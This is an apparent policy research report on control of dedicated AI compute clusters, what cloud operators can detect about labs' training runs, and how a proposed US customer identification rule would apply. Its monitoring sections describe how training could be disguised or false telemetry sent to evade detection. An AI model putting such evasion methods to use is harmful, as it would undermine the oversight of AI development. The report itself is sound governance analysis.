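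| Drivers and low-level chip code | Amazon supplies the driver (inferred); joint work on optimization (documented) | OpenAI (inferred) | Unknown | Anthropic writes much of the code (inferred); driver unknown |
| Network joining the chips | Amazon (documented) | Oracle (inferred) | Microsoft, including links between sites (documented) | SPV owns the equipment (documented); who configures it is unknown |
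| Virtualization | Nitro hypervisor (inferred) | None, bare metal (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scheduler | Anthropic decides which work goes to Amazon (documented) and probably schedules it there (inferred) | OpenAI (inferred) | Microsoft divides capacity among users (inferred); who schedules each user's jobs is unknown | Anthropic (inferred) |
| Keys and weights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

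Companies document the parts they want to advertise, such as cooling and networks. They have good security reasons not to publish who has access to the management controllers or the keys, so a regulator would have to ask them for this information.

The leased TPUs have the most unknowns because there is no standard cloud product from which to infer the missing details. The most important unknown is who runs the servers' management controllers. If a cluster operator such as Fluidstack does, it can turn off individual servers much as Oracle can. If Anthropic does, an outside company may be able to stop a server only by cutting its power or unplugging it.

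### What co-design changes

Labs increasingly help design the systems they rent. Amazon says Anthropic's engineers communicate almost daily with engineers at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on matters ranging from low-level optimization to the architecture of future Trainium chips. Anthropic's contract covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations, so Anthropic is helping to shape hardware it has already agreed to use. Microsoft traces Fairwater's design to a 2019 supercomputer it developed with OpenAI.

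This gives a lab influence over the hardware, but Amazon still decides what it builds. More than 100,000 customers use Trainium, which gives Amazon a reason to refuse a change that would suit only Anthropic.

In low-level chip code, a kernel is a small program that specifies exactly how a chip carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Chip makers have traditionally supplied most kernels. A lab that writes its own controls what the chip does in much finer detail and depends less on the chip maker's engineers.

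According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model took about three days to write or adapt almost all the kernels needed to run one Anthropic model on AMD's MI355X processors. Anthropic says the same job used to take dozens of engineers six to 12 months. Anthropic was selling shares when it made the claim. The claim also covers only prompt processing, the step in which a model reads a request before it answers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic could move a training run to new chips in three days. But AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said she asked whether her team was helping the Anthropic engineer on the project and was told that Anthropic didn't need any help.

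A lab can also influence its supplier. Under an agreement from July 2026, AMD uses Anthropic's Claude to speed up work on ROCm, AMD's software platform for AI chips. AMD still chooses what to release, and Anthropic's kernels run on AMD's firmware.

Designing its own chip would give Anthropic more control than writing kernels does. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported in August that the company plans to develop one. If Anthropic also kept the keys that sign the chip's firmware, it would take over the role that Nvidia or Amazon has now. Another company could still own the chips and the building, and could turn the chips off.

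### Anthropic's layer across suppliers

Anthropic distributes work across its suppliers' chips with its own software, which its prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". The software took years of investment, according to Forlini. Anthropic describes the result as "one fungible pool of compute", meaning one part can stand in for another.

A supplier has less power to stop a specific job if the customer can move that job elsewhere. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Suppose a supplier provided 20% of Anthropic's capacity and shut it off to halt a training run. Anthropic could move the run elsewhere and cut other research instead. The supplier would reduce Anthropic's total capacity, but Anthropic would decide which projects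 to cut.

Moving work to other hardware is difficult for two reasons. Anthropic says that demand consistently exceeds its compute, so it has no idle reserve, and any work it moves displaces other work. The chips also aren't fully interchangeable. A finished model that already runs on several kinds of chip can move quickly, but a half-finished training run depends on code and settings for particular hardware, and on having enough of that hardware in one place.

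Microsoft also calls its capacity fungible, but it means that its machines can serve different customers, whereas Anthropic's pool combines machines from different suppliers. An Azure server could belong to both pools. Microsoft would decide, subject to the contract, whether Anthropic had the server, and Anthropic would decide which of its jobs ran on it.

The orchestration layer also depends on each supplier's permission to connect. If Amazon closed Anthropic's accounts, the software could send nothing to New Carlisle.

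### What the contracts allow

| | Stop everything | Stop one job | Change what runs | Main contractual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord or building operator | Yes, by cutting power or cooling | Only if the job has a hall or building to itself | No | Tenant's right to undisturbed use |
| Cloud company that owns the chips | Yes | By name on a managed service; on bare metal, only by cutting off the right machines | Can reassign machines; little power over the lab's own code | Duty to deliver capacity; suspension terms mostly unpublished |
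| Chip-leasing SPV | Only by taking the chips back after a default | No | No | Can't cancel except on default |
| Lab | Yes, for its own work | Yes | Yes | Supplier's terms of use; payments continue |

In an emergency, a right to suspend service matters more than a right to end the contract. Suspension can take effect within minutes and may last only a day, while ending a contract usually involves notice and time to fix the problem. However, the published terms of Anthropic's deals are almost entirely about ending them.

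Standard cloud terms usually let the provider suspend a customer who doesn't pay, breaks the acceptable-use rules or endangers the provider's systems. A lab that commits $100 billion can negotiate narrower suspension rights, but nobody outside these deals knows whether Anthropic or OpenAI did. Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", CNA reported. Such warnings cover anything that might go wrong, so this one isn't evidence that any supplier has a contractual right to curtail Anthropic's compute.

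The terms for ending a contract give some idea of what a supplier would lose through a wrongful shutdown. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have time to fix a breach before Anthropic can leave over it, so they might lose only payments if the interruption is short. SpaceX can cancel on 90 days' notice, which is too slow for an emergency. Microsoft says jobs that would otherwise take several months can finish in weeks on its linked sites, so a training run could finish before a 90-day notice expired.

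Even less is public about OpenAI. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a contract tracker's summary, attributes about $300 billion of Oracle's contracts to OpenAI's Stargate deal. It reports no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contract value. Oracle is clearly technically able to disconnect Abilene's servers, but it is unknown whether Oracle is allowed to do so while OpenAI is paying, or for what reasons.

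The chip-leasing SPV has the least day-to-day control, because it has no staff at the machines and no passwords to them. After a default it could repossess the TPUs, but it would need to enter someone else's building to get them. Lenders usually ask the landlord to agree to that access in advance.

The lease limits what a landlord can do, and normally entitles the tenant to use the building without interference, except for emergencies and agreed maintenance. The Abilene landlord's obligations are apparently to Oracle, so OpenAI might have no direct claim against the landlord for an unjustified shutdown. OpenAI's remedy would then depend on its contract with Oracle.

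The lab can use all three powers over its own work, but a complete stop would be expensive. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything. If Anthropic stopped all work on that capacity and still owed the full amount, a one-day pause would cost about $280 million and a two-week pause about $4 billion. Pausing a single training run would cost far less, because Anthropic could use the machines for other work.

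A government order could override most of these contractual limits, but it would need to go to a company with the power to carry it out. An order to the landlord would stop OpenAI from answering users' requests as well as from training. An order to the lab could stop one training run, but the government would be relying on the lab to comply. The cloud company is the obvious backup, but on bare metal, unlike the lab, it may not know which machines the run is using. It would have to find out before it could stop only that run.

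## What can the operator see of the lab's work?

A cloud company has plenty of evidence for detecting a training run on its own machines, even if it never reads the lab's code or data. Servers draw electricity, exchange traffic, write to storage and break down, and the company already measures most of this to run the site and send bills. The measurements can show that a large job ran and how much computation was possible. They can probably also show whether the job resembled training or inference, although the published tests used far fewer chips than Abilene has. They don't show what the lab was training or why.

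### Who receives which signal

| Signal | Who normally receives it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | Utility and building operator for the site; hardware operator for racks and servers | The machines are busy; fast readings may show the rhythm of training |
| Chip-hours | Cloud-service operator, through billing | The most computation the lab could have done |
| Chip readings, such as utilization and memory use | Whoever runs the server's operating system; the hardware operator gets some through management controllers | Training or inference |
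| Traffic between servers | Network operator | Which machines share a job |
| Traffic leaving the site | Network operator | Whether the machines are serving outside users |
| Faults and repairs | Hardware operator | Heavy use; a large synchronized job, if one fault idles many machines |
| Storage volumes | Operator of the storage service | Regular checkpoints, and the rough size of the model |

Drawing partly on interviews with six commercial compute providers, Heim and colleagues found that providers already routinely keep billing records and measure power and network use across a cluster. Some also collect readings from individual servers. Customers can hardly alter the billing records, but they can change the other measurements by restructuring their work, which would probably slow it down.

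At New Carlisle, Amazon presumably receives every signal in the table. At Abilene, Crusoe can measure the buildings' electricity and Oracle can measure most of the rest. Chip readings may be an exception, because software collects them through the driver, which OpenAI probably controls. For those readings, Oracle might get only what the management controllers report, unless OpenAI agreed to share more.

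Electricity readings also depend on where the meter is. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. Power arrives through main switchboards of about 3 megawatts each, then passes through smaller switchboards and panels to the racks. Meta found that the racks' own power supplies consistently overstate consumption, so it corrects their readings with sensors in the panels. Meta can do this because it runs both the panels and the racks. On a leased campus, the panels would normally be the landlord's and the racks the tenant's.

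Storage gives rougher clues. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a training checkpoint is usually several times larger because it includes the optimizer's working data. A storage operator that received bursts of this size at regular intervals could guess that a large model was in training, even if it couldn't decrypt the files.

### How much computation was possible?

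Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting". The simplest version multiplies the chips' peak speed by how long the customer had them and by an assumed utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

Epoch AI put the six Abilene buildings that Oracle had delivered by September 10, 2026 at 764,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization:

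- 764,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 3.02 × 10^20 operations per second
- 3.02 × 10^20 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.61 × 10^25 operations per day
- 2.61 × 10^25 × 90 days ≈ 2.35 × 10^27 operations

The revoked 2023 executive order had required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. These six buildings could pass that threshold in about four days, and all eight could pass it in less than three days.

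The estimate limits how large a training run could have been, but it doesn't show whether one took place. The 2.35 × 10^27 operations could be one run, 23 separate runs of 10^26, or three months of answering users' requests. A run that reached 10^26 operations over 90 days would need only about 32,500 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the delivered capacity, and the bill for the campus would look the same with or without it.

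The 40% is also an assumption. With every chip at full speed, the ceiling is about 5.9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, and 8-bit arithmetic would double it. The campus total could miss part of a run, because a lab can continue training on another supplier's machines. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total.

Electricity use is a poor measure of chip-hours. Ardestani and colleagues report that the GB200 delivers twice the performance per watt of the older H100, so a landlord who knew only the megawatts could misjudge the computing done by a factor of two. The estimate is even less reliable if the lab deliberately conceals work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from tests on Nvidia A100 chips that a power record alone might fail to rule out hidden work as large as the machine's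 entire declared capacity, because the energy used per operation varies widely.

### Does the work look like training?

In inference, a model only runs forward, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update that changes them. The chips also pause at every training step to share results. These differences affect power use, memory use and network traffic.

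Heim and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a frontier training run would stand out by its tens of thousands of chips, steady utilization, regular communication patterns and limited internet traffic. Their evidence came from smaller research systems. Tang and Chen had released labeled monitoring logs from an MIT cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), and classifiers built on that data distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, which is a different task from distinguishing training from inference. Heim and colleagues also warned that researchers had run most of the labeled jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could lead to a false report to a regulator.

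#### Readings from the chips

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether standard chip readings can distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, 100,000 chips answering users' requests would produce around 3,000 false alarms at any moment, unless the operator combined readings from chips on the same job.

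They also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. It caught only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguises when it had not seen them before. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips.

These results hold only if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the host's operating system. A bare-metal customer does, so a lab with bare-metal servers could send its provider false readings.

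#### Measuring the current from outside

A sensor clamped around a power cable avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current to one Nvidia H200 in 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the most recognizable part of training. They tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise still escaped the main classifier fairly often, but adding a rule to detect the weight update raised detection to at least 98%.

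Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method by recording only permitted work (inference and idling) and flagging anything that looked different. On one H200 running a small model, the check caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

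Kimpson's method could suit a lab that declares a hall to be for inference only. However, the inspector would have to be sure that the lab ran only inference during the original recording. If the lab also trained a model during that time, the check could treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a problem.

#### Network traffic

A cloud company already has access to another useful source, the switches between its servers. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, built a system for a production training platform whose operators knew which machines each customer rented but not how many jobs the customer was running on them. It uses only records of which chips exchanged data, when and how much:

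1. Chips that exchange data probably belong to the same job, so the system groups them.
2. It merges groups that occupy the same set of servers, because switches can't see traffic inside a server.
3. It uses the sizes of the transfers to work out how the customer divided the model and data among the chips.
4. It uses the gaps between transfers to find where each training step begins and ends.

Jiang and colleagues report that their system identified the jobs, and how customers had divided them, with 100% accuracy from one minute of records. This is close to what Oracle would need to find OpenAI's training run on bare metal. But the platform was built for training, so their system didn't have to distinguish training from inference, and the platform's customers had no reason to hide their work.

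#### Power at the level of the site

During a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then pause together, which makes the campus's power use rise and fall. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that utilities have begun to flag these fast swings as a reliability concern, so a utility may notice training without looking for it.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm, about one cycle per second, as it drifts. Using a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of five-minute windows of training, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of the windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to train an equally good model.

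All the power data in that study was simulated, and the main training run used 90% of the computing power. A run that shared a campus with a large inference service would be harder to find. The method detects a rhythm in power use, which some inference work also produces. Equipment that protects the grid could hide the signal from the utility altogether. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that turns sudden power swings into gradual changes. A meter on the racks' side of that equipment might still pick up the rhythm.

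### Has anyone tested this on a whole campus?

None of these studies tested a classifier on measurements from a campus the size of Abilene, which should have close to 400,000 processors when complete. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used servers with at most eight. Jiang and colleagues, who came closest, describe picking out jobs among tens of thousands of chips, though the cluster they show in detail has 2,880. Meta's measurements are from a real site with 83,000 chips, but Meta collected them to manage power, not to classify work.

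Some power signals could be clearer at a larger scale. If the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, while unrelated fluctuations in the same chips would grow only about a hundredfold. This helps site-level power monitoring of one large synchronized run, but not of a campus running many jobs. Companies could test this with their existing data, but facility-scale power measurements are generally proprietary.

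### What stays hidden

Even a perfect classifier would say only "training" or "inference". Several things that matter more for safety would stay hidden:

- The model. The size of a job suggests a large model, but not which one or what it can do.
- The data. Training on computer code and training on biological sequences can produce much the same power and traffic patterns. The 2023 executive order had separate reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a provider couldn't apply such a rule from these signals.
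- The purpose. A test of a new training method can look like the first days of a commercial model.
- Evaluation results. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a form of inference, so the operator might see that machines were answering questions, but not the answers.
- The person responsible. The cloud company may know which of the lab's accounts reserved the machines. The lab's own records show which employee started a job, and which user sent a request.

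### Encryption and privacy terms

Confidential computing, which blocks the server from reading the processor's memory, removes the most direct way for a cloud company to learn what a job is. It doesn't hide the bill, the electricity use or the fact that two servers are exchanging data. Ordinary network encryption hides a message's content but usually leaves its size, timing and destination visible. Jiang and colleagues' method needs little more than those three details.

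The same technology could let a lab reveal more about its work without exposing the model, because the chip can sign a statement that, for example, the lab ran a particular safety test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests that hardware-backed reports could give more confidence that measurements came from the monitored chips, which would help with false readings on bare metal. When Heim and colleagues reviewed these techniques in 2024, nobody had fully validated them in commercial use.

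Contracts further limit what the operator can see. In their standard terms, cloud companies generally promise not to look at customer data without permission unless they need to keep the system working or the law compels them. The strictest protections don't cover usage records, but Heim and colleagues say providers should spell out how they collect, store and use them. The privacy terms for Abilene and Project Rainier aren't public. A lab has good reason to negotiate strict terms, especially with a cloud company that is also a competitor. Such terms could let the cloud company use traffic records for repairs but not to work out how the lab trains its models.

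### Landlord, chip owner and cloud company compared

A landlord can tell when a building was busy and, if it has fast meters, perhaps whether the load looked like training. It is a weak source for estimating how much computation was done, because it may not know which chips are inside or how the tenant has configured them.

A chip owner that only leases out equipment should know what hardware it supplied but may not know whether it was switched on. The SPV that owns Anthropic's TPUs, for example, should know exactly how many it bought and of what type, so it can calculate the most they could have computed during the lease. Its purchase records and the landlord's meter readings together would give a much better estimate of the computing done than either alone.

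The cloud company is the best outside source on the lab's work because it has the chip-hour and network records and usually knows the hardware. Oracle and Amazon also own chips, but most of what they know comes from running the service. When there is no cloud company, as under Anthropic Direct, the cluster operator might hold the network records. If Anthropic configured the switches itself, no outside company might have them.

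### Does having only one tenant help?

A single tenant makes it easier to total a lab's computing. Oracle, for example, can attribute all the computing in Abilene's eight buildings to OpenAI. Declarations also become more practical, because the lab could say which halls it uses for training and the cloud company could check that against power use and network traffic.

It helps the operator much less in identifying the type of work. A frontier lab trains models, tests them, runs experiments and serves users, sometimes on the same machines, as Anthropic has done at Project Rainier. On a shared cloud, a customer may buy training and inference as separate services, which labels each for the provider, but one large bare-metal reservation has no such labels.

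Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference within one job. The model produces many answers, software scores them, and the lab uses the scores to update the weights. Much of the computation is inference, though its purpose is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the boundary between training and inference may become unreliable as developers use more computation at inference and fine-tuning becomes more powerful.

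Network records would probably help most, because they can separate groups of machines that don't communicate with each other. A reinforcement-learning job might still appear as one group that generates answers and another that updates the model, linked by regular transfers of new weights. The cloud company could see that the groups were connected, but it would need the lab to explain what each group was doing.

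## Would the 2024 proposed US customer identification rule cover a dedicated cluster?

The rule that the US Commerce Department proposed on January 29, 2024 would almost certainly cover a cluster of servers reserved for one lab. If the lab is American, though, the cluster's supplier would have to do very little to comply.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed the rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

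### Two executive orders, one revoked

President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for theft and espionage, then moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opens an account. The order relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency. This helps explain why the duties apply only to foreign customers.

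Commerce asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Before Commerce published a proposal, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. That order added the reports on AI training and a requirement that foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their own customers. The 2024 proposal was meant to carry out both orders.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. He left his own 2021 order in place. The revocation didn't cancel the proposal, whose statement of legal authority cites the 2021 order and never mentions Biden's. But it removed the only explicit instruction to collect reports on AI training. Commerce could argue that the 2021 order is enough to require those reports, because it lets the department use emergency powers to carry out the order's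 purposes, which include deterring foreign cyberattacks. That argument is strained because the order never mentions AI. The reseller duty is easier to defend, since the 2021 order describes foreign resellers as part of the problem and calls for procedures to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee".

Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024, and appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposal by December 2026, though the evidence is thin. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on an independent site that follows Federal Register documents, had no final rule matched to the proposal in February 2026, and no later final rule or withdrawal notice has been found. The proposal is probably still formally pending but inactive. The November 2026 export rule on remote access to AI chips doesn't formally replace it, since that rule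 has its own regulatory number, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### What a provider would have to do

Each US provider would write a customer identification program suited to its size and risks. Under the program it would:

- find out whether each customer, and each of the customer's beneficial owners, is a US person;
- collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses it uses to reach the account;
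- verify the foreign customer's identity before opening the account, using documents or other methods;
- decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account it can't verify;
- keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it;
- certify the program to Commerce every year.

A US company that resells another company's IaaS would count as a provider, although it could adopt the original provider's customer identification program. The rule would not apply directly to foreign resellers, so the US provider would have to make sure that each one had its own program, give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller hadn't fixed a problem.

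Under a separate AI training reporting duty, a provider would have 15 days to report a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that results, or could result, in the training of a covered model. The report would name the foreign person, give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of AI chip, and describe how the customer protects the model's weights. It would also list any security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code. A provider couldn't avoid reporting by staying deliberately ignorant, because the proposal defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable and willful avoidance of the facts.

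Commerce could exempt a provider that runs a good program against abuse of its services, but the exemption wouldn't cover the training reports. The maximum civil penalty would be the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, which would be $20 billion for a foreign lab's $10 billion campus contract.

### Is a dedicated cluster IaaS?

The proposal takes its definition of IaaS almost word for word from the 2021 order. A dedicated cluster seems to satisfy every part of that definition.

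The first is a product or service "offered to a consumer". A lab would have a weak argument that a privately negotiated contract for a whole campus isn't an offer to a consumer, because the proposal defines a customer as any individual or entity that contracts with a provider for an account. It also doesn't require a public price list. One of its examples of a reportable deal is a foreign corporation signing an agreement to train a specific model on a US provider's machines.

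The product must also provide processing, storage, networks or "other fundamental computing resources", and the customer must be able to run software that the provider hasn't chosen in advance, including operating systems. Frontier labs rent clusters to run software they choose themselves.

The definition adds that the customer "typically" doesn't control most of the underlying hardware but does control the operating systems, storage and applications. The word "typically" makes this a description, not a strict condition, so a lab that had negotiated unusual access to the servers' firmware wouldn't fall outside the definition for that reason alone.

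The definition covers both "managed" services, where the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, and "unmanaged" ones, where the provider is only responsible for keeping the product available. Oracle is therefore still supplying IaaS if it provides OpenAI with bare metal.

The definition also covers "dedicated" products, in which one person gets all the computing resources of a physical machine, and gives bare-metal servers as the example. It applies to each machine separately and sets no maximum number, so if one dedicated server is IaaS, a hall with 10,000 of them is too.

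Calling the contract a lease wouldn't exempt the provider from the rule. The proposal's introduction describes IaaS as the use of servers "offered for rent or lease", so a contract could put a leased asset on the lab's balance sheet and still be IaaS. The provider doesn't have to own the chips either, because a US provider is any US person that "offers" an IaaS product, and a company can offer machines that it leases from someone else.

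The provider has to be a US person, which leaves a possible gap. Nscale, which is to supply Anthropic from a campus in West Virginia, is based in London. Its service there would be a US product, because that term includes anything operated on US territory. But if a British company signed the contract and owned the machines, it might be neither a US provider nor a reseller of one. Commerce could reply that the definition of a US person includes "any person located in the United States", which may cover a foreign company with a campus there. There would be no gap if an American subsidiary signed the contract.

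### Is the customer foreign?

Under the proposal, once a provider has established that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the account "will not be subject to any other regulation in this subpart". The training report is in the same subpart, so it would not be required for that account either.

A US person can be a citizen, a permanent resident, an organization formed under American law, or anyone located in the United States. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. Commerce left "substantial control" undefined and asked for comments on what it should mean.

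OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and no individual appears to own a quarter of either. Their senior managers mostly work in the United States, which makes those managers US persons under the proposal whatever their nationality. Both labs' suppliers could therefore quickly confirm that the exemption applies. The suppliers would need to check again if the account gained a foreign beneficial owner or if the lab resold some of the capacity to a foreign company.

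The words "for, or on behalf of" are harder to apply when a US customer does work for a foreign person. If OpenAI used Abilene to train a custom model for a foreign government, the transaction would be for a foreign person but on a US company's account. The exemption probably takes precedence, so Oracle wouldn't have to report the training, and it might not know about it anyway.

OpenAI itself might have to report. In one of the proposal's examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on computers housed in another company's building, and the US company is responsible for the report. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, which places the duty on IaaS providers, because a company that trains a model for a client isn't obviously renting out a machine on which the client can run software of its choice. A final rule would have needed to say whether AI labs could count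 as IaaS providers.

### Five cases

Under the proposal, the questions for each arrangement below are whether there is a US provider, an IaaS product, an account, and a customer whose identity the provider would have to verify or whose training runs it would have to report. The proposal defines an account as a formal business relationship for supplying IaaS in which transactions are recorded.

#### Crusoe's venture leases buildings to Oracle

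Crusoe's venture supplies buildings, power and cooling, none of which is a computing resource. It therefore offers no IaaS product, so it is not an IaaS provider and has no IaaS accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the same reasoning to exclude companies that register internet domain names, because they give the customer no processing, storage or network.

The lease would fail the software part of the definition even if the landlord installed some of the cables. "Networks" are on the list of computing resources, but a tenant can't install an operating system on a cable. The custom-training example supports this reading, since the building's owner has no duty to report there. Crusoe also sells cloud computing, and it would be a provider in that business.

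#### Oracle supplies OpenAI

Oracle is a US provider, the servers are an IaaS product, and the contract creates an account. Because OpenAI is a US person, Oracle would not have to verify or report anyone beyond the initial check.

It would be slightly less clear whether the rule covered any chips that OpenAI had bought and asked Oracle to run, because OpenAI would then be supplying some of the processing itself. Oracle would presumably still provide the network, the storage and the servers around the chips, which is probably enough for the rule to apply.

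#### Amazon supplies Anthropic

Project Rainier is the easiest case to classify because it is part of EC2, a standard example of IaaS. The result is the same as for Oracle. Rainier spans several states and Amazon may move work between them, but neither fact changes the result, because an account is a relationship with a customer and isn't tied to a building.

Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and its supplier, and another of the proposal's examples describes a similar deal. In it, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. The investor would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train a covered model. An arrangement like Amazon's would therefore be reportable if Anthropic were foreign.

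#### A special-purpose vehicle leases chips to a lab

It is debatable whether this arrangement is IaaS. On a literal reading of the proposed rule, the vehicle offers a product that provides processing, and the lab can run whatever it likes on it. The lab also gets the whole machine, as it would with a dedicated server.

The rest of the text suggests that the definition wasn't written with such leases in mind. The introduction says IaaS customers avoid the direct costs of maintaining and operating the servers, whereas a lab that leases racks has to find a building, electricity and technicians for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security also describes its definition as covering services in which a customer pays a third party for access to hardware that the customer doesn't manage or control. Even the provider of an "unmanaged" service has to keep the product available, which a vehicle that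 only holds title and collects rent doesn't do.

The vehicle is therefore probably not a provider. If it were, it would have to record the internet addresses from which a foreign lab logged in to machines the vehicle can't monitor. A cluster operator such as Fluidstack could be the provider instead, if it supplied the lab with working servers. If it only repaired the servers, the campus might have no provider at all.

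For Anthropic's leased TPUs the answer has no practical effect, because Anthropic is a US person either way.

#### A foreign-owned lab takes a whole US campus

Here the duties could matter, but they would depend on how the lab arranged the deal.

If a foreign company signed with an American cloud company, the whole rule would apply. The provider would have to verify the company and its beneficial owners before opening the account, and report its large training runs. Microsoft may already have a smaller arrangement of this kind at Fairwater Atlanta, which the French developer Mistral AI reportedly uses. Microsoft would have to verify Mistral, even though Mistral shares the site with American users, and report any covered model Mistral trained there.

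If the foreign company set up an American subsidiary to sign the contract, the subsidiary would be a US person. Whether the rule covered it would then depend on its beneficial owners, who can only be individuals. If the foreign parent had thousands of small shareholders, there might be no individual with a stake above 25%, and the provider would have to rely on the undefined test of substantial control.

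The proposal also doesn't explain how to count ownership held through other companies. Suppose a founder who lives abroad owns 40% of a foreign parent, which owns 60% of the American lab. Multiplying the shares gives the founder 24% of the lab, just under the limit. But if the founder controls the parent's decisions, the founder arguably controls its entire 60% stake. The words "owns or controls" favor this second reading. If the founder moved to California, they would become a US person and the lab might be exempt.

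The foreign lab could also rent only the building and bring its own chips. The rule then wouldn't apply, even to a campus as large as Abilene, because there would be no IaaS provider.

| Case | US provider? | IaaS product? | Account? | Customer to verify or report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's venture and Oracle | No, in its role as landlord | No | No | No |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, OpenAI is a US person |
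| Amazon and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, Anthropic is a US person |
| Chip-leasing vehicle and a lab | Probably not | Debatable, probably not | Probably not | No, for a US lab |
| Foreign lab signs with a US cloud company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign lab signs through a US subsidiary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on its beneficial owners |
| Foreign lab brings its own chips | No | No | No | No |

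### Privacy, cost and vagueness

Some of the objections to the proposal are much weaker for a campus than for an ordinary cloud.

The most specific legal objection concerns the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts what communications and computing companies may tell the government about their customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that a training report would include email addresses, telephone numbers and payment details. The group says the act bars providers from handing these over without a subpoena or other legal process. It asked Commerce to drop the compelled disclosures, limit them to companies outside the act, or explain how the disclosures comply with it.

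Commerce hadn't really answered this in advance. The introduction to its proposed rule responds to earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law with a general assurance that the information is either unprotected or covered by an exemption. Customer consent is a simpler solution on a campus, because the act allows a provider to disclose records with it. A cloud company could write that consent into the contract, which both sides' lawyers will negotiate anyway. This would be less satisfactory for an individual who rents one server and has to accept the standard terms.

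CDT also objected that American users would have to document that they were American, and that providers would store too much personal data for too long. Commerce had made one concession by leaving out the national identification numbers requested in the 2021 order, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary to collect. For a corporate tenant, proof of incorporation is a public record, and the personal data would mostly concern a few owners and account administrators.

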